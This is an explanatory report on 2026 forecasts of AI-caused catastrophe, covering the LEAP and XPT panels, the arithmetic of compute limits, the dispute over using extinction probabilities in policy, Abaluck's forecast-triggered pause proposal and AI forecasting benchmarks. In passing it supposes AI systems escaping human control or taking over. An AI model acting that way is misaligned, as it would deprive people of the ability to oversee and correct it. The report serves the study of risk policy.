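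| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 |

FRI's summary of a fivefold increase matches the forecasts for the two later dates. The ratio for 2030 is more than twice as large, probably because an AI system that only assists people has little chance of killing a tenth of humanity within four years.

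These experts were less worried than the AI specialists in the XPT, whose median for the same harm by 2100 was 12% without any assumption about rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in an earlier wave, the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. These figures are only approximately probabilities, because the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the weighted average over all three scenarios is between 4% and 8%. That is well below 12%, even though AI had advanced much further by 2026 than most XPT participants expected. A likely reason is that the XPT attracted many people who already worked on existential risk.

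FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid AI progress, the experts' median probability of one by 2100 was 15%. FRI calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI and then took the median, which avoids the problem with comparing group medians. The median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Some participants thought AI would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, while those who gave lower shares treated the other dangers as largely separate.

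FRI's announcement of the results includes the superforecasters' forecasts for a lesser disaster but not for the catastrophe. Participants estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Participants most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts on this question, whereas in the XPT they were less worried. This fits the superforecasters' review of Carlsmith's argument, in which they doubted a takeover far more than a costly failure.

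This question also allows a rough check on the Delphi study. Both LEAP groups gave a 50% chance that the disaster, if it happens, comes by 2035, and a 25% chance for 2031. Assuming the 2031 figure is also conditional, the overall chance by then is about 16% for the experts (0.25 × 62%) and 18% for the superforecasters. The Delphi experts put the risk from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5% by 2030. A single event that killed a million people or cost over $100 billion would meet both studies' definitions, but LEAP's also includes events that kill only 50, so its estimates should be higher than the Delphi figure, not lower.

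The figures do not flatly contradict each other, because the Delphi scale includes political harms and loss of privacy, and its experts may have added up losses from many incidents. The Delphi figures are also averages, while LEAP's are medians. Reading the Delphi percentages as the chance of a single disaster would probably overstate what forecasters on other panels believe.

### From slow progress to compute limits

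Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. Their reasoning lends some support to slowing AI down, and compute limits are the most direct way to try. But a compute limit would reduce the risk by the full 8 points, from 10% to 2%, only if rapid progress were otherwise certain and the limit made slow progress certain.

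Suppose an invented forecaster accepts LEAP's medians for 2100 and adds a guess of 5% for moderate progress. She also has a view on how far compute limits would change the speed of AI:

| Progress by 2030 | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | Chance without limits | Chance with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2% | 25% | 45% |
| Moderate | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Rapid | 10% | 25% | 10% |

Her overall risk follows from multiplying across the rows:

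- without limits: 0.25 × 2% + 0.50 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% = 5.5%
- with limits: 0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 5% + 0.10 × 10% = 4.15%

The limits lower the risk by 1.35 points, about a quarter of the baseline and a sixth of the 8-point gap. This result depends on figures she invented for how the limits change the speed of AI, since the ninth wave has no such figures. The closest published forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers an earlier wave on when rapid progress would arrive. Those forecasts help with the column for a world without limits, although they already include some chance that governments intervene.

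She has also assumed that limits affect only the speed of AI, so that a world slowed by limits is as safe as one that is slow for other reasons. That is doubtful. Progress in LEAP's slow scenario may be slow because the technology turned out to be hard to develop. Under compute limits, the technology could be as promising as ever, with companies improving their algorithms while they wait for the limits to end. If the limits then lapsed, or one country evaded them, AI might advance suddenly. The workshop's participants also expected limits to leave more developers at the forefront, which could intensify the race. However, a government that limits compute has to track who is training large models, and this could make every scenario safer.

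Here is what those possibilities would do to her estimate if the chances of each speed stay the same:

| Assumption about worlds with limits | Risk if slow / moderate / rapid | Overall risk with limits | Reduction from 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits change only the speed | 2% / 5% / 10% | 4.15% | 1.35 points |
| Monitoring also makes AI safer | 2% / 4% / 8% | 3.5% | 2 points |
| Progress catches up suddenly when limits end | 4% / 6% / 10% | 5.5% | none |

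A forecaster could agree with LEAP's experts about the danger of rapid progress and still think that compute limits achieve nothing, while another could think that they remove more than a third of the risk. To find out how the panel expects compute limits to affect risk, FRI would have to ask for the risk with and without them, and specify how strict the limits are, how long they last and which countries take part.

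A decision would also have to weigh the drawbacks of slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the tenth wave of LEAP, lists among the possible benefits of rapid progress over a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. A compute limit would delay some of those benefits, and estimating the length of the delay presents the same difficulty.

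One set of forecasts from the ninth wave can be checked against real data much sooner. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $35 billion in 2028 if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion. At most one of the two scenarios can occur, but the outcome would at least show whether experts tend to overestimate or underestimate the harm at a given level of AI.

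### Will governments restrict a release?

The ninth wave included one question about government action, which covered the adoption of a policy rather than its effect. Participants forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. The experts' median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

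Those who expected an early restriction thought AI was already dangerous enough to prompt one. They pointed to Anthropic, which had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and to powers under the EU's AI Act due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of stopping its release.

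On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This nearly settled the question, but the Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the directive did not restrict an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The institute left the question open and planned to watch what the government did about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and related models.

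In August, Sentinel (2026), a group that monitors global risks, reported that the White House might extend its AI framework to models with openly available weights. This would pressure their developers to submit them for government testing before release. Testing would not meet FRI's condition either unless a government used the results to block or limit a release.

Scoring requires a strict reading of the rules, so the 50% forecast covers only one kind of intervention, a government blocking a model's release. The answer would still be no if governments did a great deal about dangerous models after release or persuaded companies to delay them. A yes would also be weak evidence about safety, because a government would be most likely to block a release after finding something alarming in the model.

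### Other surveys of 2026

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security specialists it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. This finding compares the risk with respondents' tolerance for it and does not estimate the effect of any policy. A respondent could find the risk intolerable and still believe that no available law would reduce it. According to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the survey opened on 30 April, just after the news about Mythos, which may have made respondents more anxious than usual.

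The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* asked more than 350 experts to score how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 29. This is a rating, not a probability, and it would be hard to say what would have to happen by 2035 for it to be right.

The headline results from these surveys and panels do not include a probability of catastrophe under licensing, mandatory audits or compute limits. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues still listed a Delphi study of possible mitigations as future work. It would assess how effective the mitigations are and how readily they could reduce each risk.

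## The 2026 dispute over using such forecasts for policy

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The post drew unusual attention, and commentators asked where such numbers come from. The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) that published estimates vary so widely because nobody knows the answer. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) asks whether swapping estimates helps people start serious conversations about regulating AI or avoid them.

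The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They first published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in October 2026 because, they say, newer estimates are no more rigorous. They object specifically to governments using probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI. In the new preface, they support putting numbers on forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

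### Why the critics reject extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their essay with the principle that the state should not limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They therefore think an official who acts on a probability must be able to explain that probability to the public, for example when banning the release of open models, which would cost some companies a great deal.

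Most risk estimates rely on past cases. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form what forecasters call a reference class. Choosing a class always takes some judgment, but for car insurance the choice changes the estimate only a little. For extinction from AI, people have proposed using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

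A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. They can model how impacts become rarer as asteroids get larger, and estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The danger from AI depends on technology and government, for which no comparable model exists. Some researchers estimate how much computing power would match a human brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

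The remaining basis for these forecasts is personal judgment. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation about how AI might kill everyone, with no quantitative model behind it.

The essay also argues that a good track record is weak evidence that a forecaster estimates tiny risks accurately. Its thought experiment involves two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to show reliably that the first has the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic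 score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects both scores alike, and a standard calculation puts the number of questions needed at roughly 100,000 under either rule. About 1,000 would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration of small risks can therefore be detected, at least where small risks are plentiful, although the essay calls it "simply empirically undetectable". But the XPT had only 38 resolved questions, and there are not 1,000 events similar to human extinction on which to test forecasters.

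Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The two deliberately leave out reasons for underestimation because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. That principle can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. Both groups in the XPT underestimated AI progress, which could have made their forecasts of risk too low.

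### Nearer outcomes and differences between forecasts

The objections weaken as outcomes become more frequent and closer in time:

| Outcome | Past cases | Usable model | Can anyone score the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on a test next year | Many | Trend in earlier scores | Yes |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | Annual totals | Trend in earlier losses | Yes |
| Human-caused epidemic in 2028 with over 100,000 deaths | Almost none | Partial, such as Righetti's | Yes, but one result reveals little |
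| Extinction from AI by 2100 | None | None | No |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts like those in the first two rows, though they warn that people may learn little about the real world from a test score. In 2024, Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that forecast but consider it nearly useless for policy, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

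The epidemic forecasts from FRI's safeguards study lie somewhere in between. They lack a long record, but biologists understand many of the steps from a DNA order to an outbreak and can test some of them.

Smaller disasters might also provide evidence about larger ones. Harford makes this argument for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project involving Philip Tetlock. In AIRO, AI systems forecast AI-caused harms ranging from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Asteroid researchers extrapolate from small events to large ones, but titotal doubts that this works for AI in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Deaths caused by AI are too few to show a trend, and any trend would describe current systems, while people worry about future ones. Counting small disasters can still correct forecasts of them, and such disasters matter to governments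 in their own right.

A policy's effect is a difference between two forecasts, and some errors cancel when a forecaster subtracts one from the other. Suppose a law really would cut a risk from 0.2% to 0.1%:

| Forecaster's error | Without the law | With the law | Absolute effect | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 50% |
| Every risk ten times too high | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 50% |
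| Every risk one point too high | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 8% |
| Thinks the law does nothing | 0.2% | 0.2% | none | none |

A forecast that a law would halve the risk could be sound even if the baseline is a guess, because someone who overstates the risk tenfold both with and without the law still gets the relative effect right. But the baseline and the effect often depend on the same missing knowledge. Someone who can't say how AI might escape human control will struggle to judge whether a licensing law would prevent it. DNA screening is easier to judge, because researchers can place suspicious test orders and count how many the sellers catch.

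A reader's comment under the essay raises another difficulty with baselines. Climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but a world without any AI safety work is hard to imagine, since a company that makes its product more obedient and reliable also makes it safer. The commenter concludes that probabilities are useless for AI risk. That conclusion is too strong for a specific law, because estimating the law's effect requires only a comparison with a world without it, in which companies still do whatever safety work is profitable.

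### The reply from forecasters

Karger gave Narayanan and Kapoor feedback on a draft. In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he defends published probabilities as a starting point for argument. He says that experts and accurate forecasters disagree and may both be wrong, but readers can say whether they are more or less worried than either group and explain why. He also argues that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether or not they write them down.

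Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, has made a similar case in a separate debate over whether forecasting deserves its funding. In his experience, the forecasts decision-makers find most helpful are often those of how much a safeguard would reduce a risk. He admits it is still hard to identify who forecasts AI accurately and to tailor such forecasts to decision-makers' needs. FRI keeps most evidence of its influence on governments and AI companies confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether the forecasts led to better decisions.

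A Metaculus product manager who used to work for FRI replied to the essay in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. The post gives the example of someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times the starting estimate. The error supports both sides of the dispute, since nobody could have found it if the post had said "very unlikely", but it also shows how easily people who work with probabilities make mistakes with very small ones.

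Karger's first point, that numbers show where people disagree, is sound but does not contradict the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting as research. They deny that a number gives a government a reason to act, and making a disagreement clearer does not give it one.

The second point is a stronger challenge because it applies to the critics too. They write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In doing so, they estimate a policy's effect on the same outcome they consider unpredictable, with no better track record or model than the forecasts they reject. Another commenter on the essay also argues that the uncertainty should count equally against confidence that restrictions are unnecessary.

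However, a decision implies only a rough forecast. A rule might cost as much as a health programme that would save 8,000 lives. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity kills at least 800 million people, so the rule is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of one by at least 8,000 ÷ 800 million, or 0.001 percentage points. If the risk is 2.13%, the XPT superforecasters' median, removing one two-thousandth of it would be enough. For someone who puts the risk at 0.0001%, removing all of it would not be.

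An official can use this method without trusting any single forecast, because she needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. The example also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that, with so many lives at stake, almost any probability a person is willing to write down justifies the rule, and much harsher ones too. They would prefer that governments choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. This approach works for measures with other benefits, such as better security at AI companies, but it offers little help with the measures in dispute, which are costly and make sense only if the danger is real.

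### Abaluck's forecasting tripwire

The economist Jason Abaluck would give forecasts a much larger role. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, argues that regulators who wait for a model to show a dangerous ability may act too late. He proposes to trigger regulation with forecasts instead:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems on different AI models.
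2. The systems get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company.
3. Each system forecasts specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the company carries on as planned.
4. If the probability crosses a set threshold, the regulator steps in, most naturally by pausing further development.
5. The pause ends once the forecast risk of resuming has stayed lower for a fixed period.

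Abaluck wants the forecasts to be as exact as a contract on a betting market. A fully specified question has five components, which he illustrates with a future OpenAI model:

| Component | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI offers GPT-7 to the public through its API before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people |
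| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Place and population | Anywhere in the world, counting human deaths |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or the access contributed substantially |

Few of the forecasts described so far meet this standard. The Metaculus workshop's 90% forecast for self-improving agents had no deadline, and the Delphi study's phrase "pragmatic mitigations" did not specify a condition. The last component is also useful because it excludes an attack by someone who had GPT-7 but did not need it. Deciding whether access "contributed substantially" could still take a long investigation.

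These forecasts estimate the risk if a company continues, not what a regulation would achieve. Abaluck agrees that a regulator would ideally want forecasts of a regulation's effects, but he expects those to depend heavily on the regulation's details. A risk forecast can show that some action is necessary without showing which action is right.

The distinction is less sharp than it looks. His example asks about a release without enhanced safeguards, and the safeguards he lists are training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, checking the identity of customers who make high-risk requests, and tiers of access. Asking the same question about a release with these safeguards would produce a forecast of their effect. If a policy's effect depends on its details, that is a reason to specify them, as FRI did for its epidemic safeguards. The proposal also involves choosing an action, because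 crossing the threshold leads to a pause, and whether a pause helps depends on details such as whether foreign rivals stop as well.

A threshold also makes the most important forecasts, those above it, impossible to check. If the systems forecast a 12% risk and the regulator pauses development, nobody learns whether 12% was too high. Abaluck would test the systems on more frequent events, such as release dates and security incidents, and require them to perform well against human forecasters before anyone relies on them. Those tests could expose a bad forecaster, but they wouldn't show whether skill at predicting release dates carries over to predicting disasters.

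He leaves the threshold for later work, saying only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. One of his suggestions for combining risks is to take the largest. Under that rule, with a threshold of 10%, five independent dangers of 8% each would not trigger action, although the chance of at least one disaster would be 34% (1 − 0.92⁵).

The proposal also conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's main principle, that a government owes its reasoning to the people its decisions affect. To protect company secrets, the systems would publish only probabilities and give their explanations only to the regulator, so neither a company ordered to stop work nor the public that lost the benefits would see the reasoning.

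### How good AI forecasters are

Abaluck judged in June 2026 that the best AI models could forecast as well as the median member of the public but not as well as superforecasters. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of AI forecasts. In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, expert forecasters had clearly beaten the best model.

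Parity means that FRI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. For the top system, from the British startup Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, so the data are consistent with equal accuracy. FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new ones in the autumn of 2026.

Good Judgment Inc., which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the claim. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated, although earlier experiments had found that teams do better. It also points out that some ForecastBench questions include a prediction market price, and that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, almost exactly tracked the prices it was given.

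Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had improved on those prices. By 11 August, 442 entrants had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their near-tie on market questions may therefore mainly reflect that both stay close to prices set by other people.

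Live contests avoid the outdated human baseline. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the site's summer tournament, the Metaculus Cup. A bot won on 5 September, and other AI systems took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck matters a lot in a contest of about fifty questions, but the win and FRI's results together make it reasonable to treat the best AI systems as roughly equal to top humans on ordinary short-term questions.

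Astral Codex Ten reports from conversations with FRI staff that, about a year earlier, FRI had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found them significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to grasp the idea fully. The account gives no scores or sample size, so the size of the gap is unknown, and today's systems may have narrowed it. FRI staff still rated them below top superforecasters. Cassi disagrees and, according to Alexander in *Open Thread 461*, already sells conditional forecasts to institutions, but a seller's confidence is weak evidence. AI systems may also find conditional questions difficult because there is rarely a market price to use as a guide.

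FRI staff described a related failure in which a forecasting system, told to assume that AI will advance quickly, raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply. Such a system would be a poor substitute for LEAP's experts in comparing scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress, and would be even worse at judging the effects of a compute limit in either scenario.

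AI systems already produce the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. According to Harford, AIRO's systems put the chance that AI will kill about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These figures are similar to those from LEAP's experts, but the agreement does little to confirm them because the systems have access to the human forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that published medians would become anchors for later estimates.

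### Testing causal forecasts in a replayable game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival players build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A forecaster reads a report on the current state of a game and predicts what will happen later. The researchers then continue the game and score the predictions. For causal questions, they use saved games to create pairs of worlds that differ only by an intervention. A country cannot test a law this way, because it cannot repeat the same decade without the law.

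In an invented example of such a test, a researcher runs the game 1,000 times from one saved position, then 1,000 times from the same position with a peace treaty added between two players. The first player loses its capital in 300 of the runs without the treaty and 200 with it, so the treaty lowers the risk from about 30% to 20%. Chance could move that 10-point difference by about 4 points either way, and more runs would narrow the margin.

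Players in ordinary games may sign treaties mostly when they are already in danger. A forecaster who has learned only that pattern will then predict that the treaty raises the risk, just as strict rules seemed to in the earlier example of 100 futures. The replay would reveal the mistake because both sets of runs start from the same position.

Astral Codex Ten described FRI's work on comparing ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts as still in progress. Early results on related skills, from the game Freeciv, are not encouraging. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities whose growth was accelerating but might suddenly change course. The same pattern appeared outside the game, including in epidemiology. Many accounts of AI risk also involve accelerating progress and a chance of abrupt disruption.

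*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two positions in the strategy game Freeciv will turn out better. In some pairs, the position with the higher current score leads to the worse outcome (a "scoreboard trap"). Six models picked correctly in 26% to 34% of the traps, worse than guessing, but in 77% to 82% of the other pairs. Traps made up 55% of pairs in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. If the models' accuracy on each kind of pair stayed the same throughout the game, they would be right about half the time early on and three-quarters of the time near the end. Anyone who judges by current results would make a similar mistake about a safety law that costs money now and prevents harm later.

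Simulated worlds can also supply many rare events, which partly answers the critics' point about track records. A researcher could generate thousands of disasters with true probabilities below 1% and see which forecasters overestimate those probabilities. However, success would validate a method only for Freeciv. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a separate benchmark that uses the game, states that good performance does not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

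Freeciv has fixed rules that a forecaster can look up, and it has no equivalent of a new technology that nobody understands. A researcher can also add a treaty to the game without changing anything else. A real licensing law has exemptions and deadlines, companies look for ways around it, and officials decide how strictly to enforce it. Abaluck expected those details to determine what a regulation achieves, and a test in Freeciv leaves them out.
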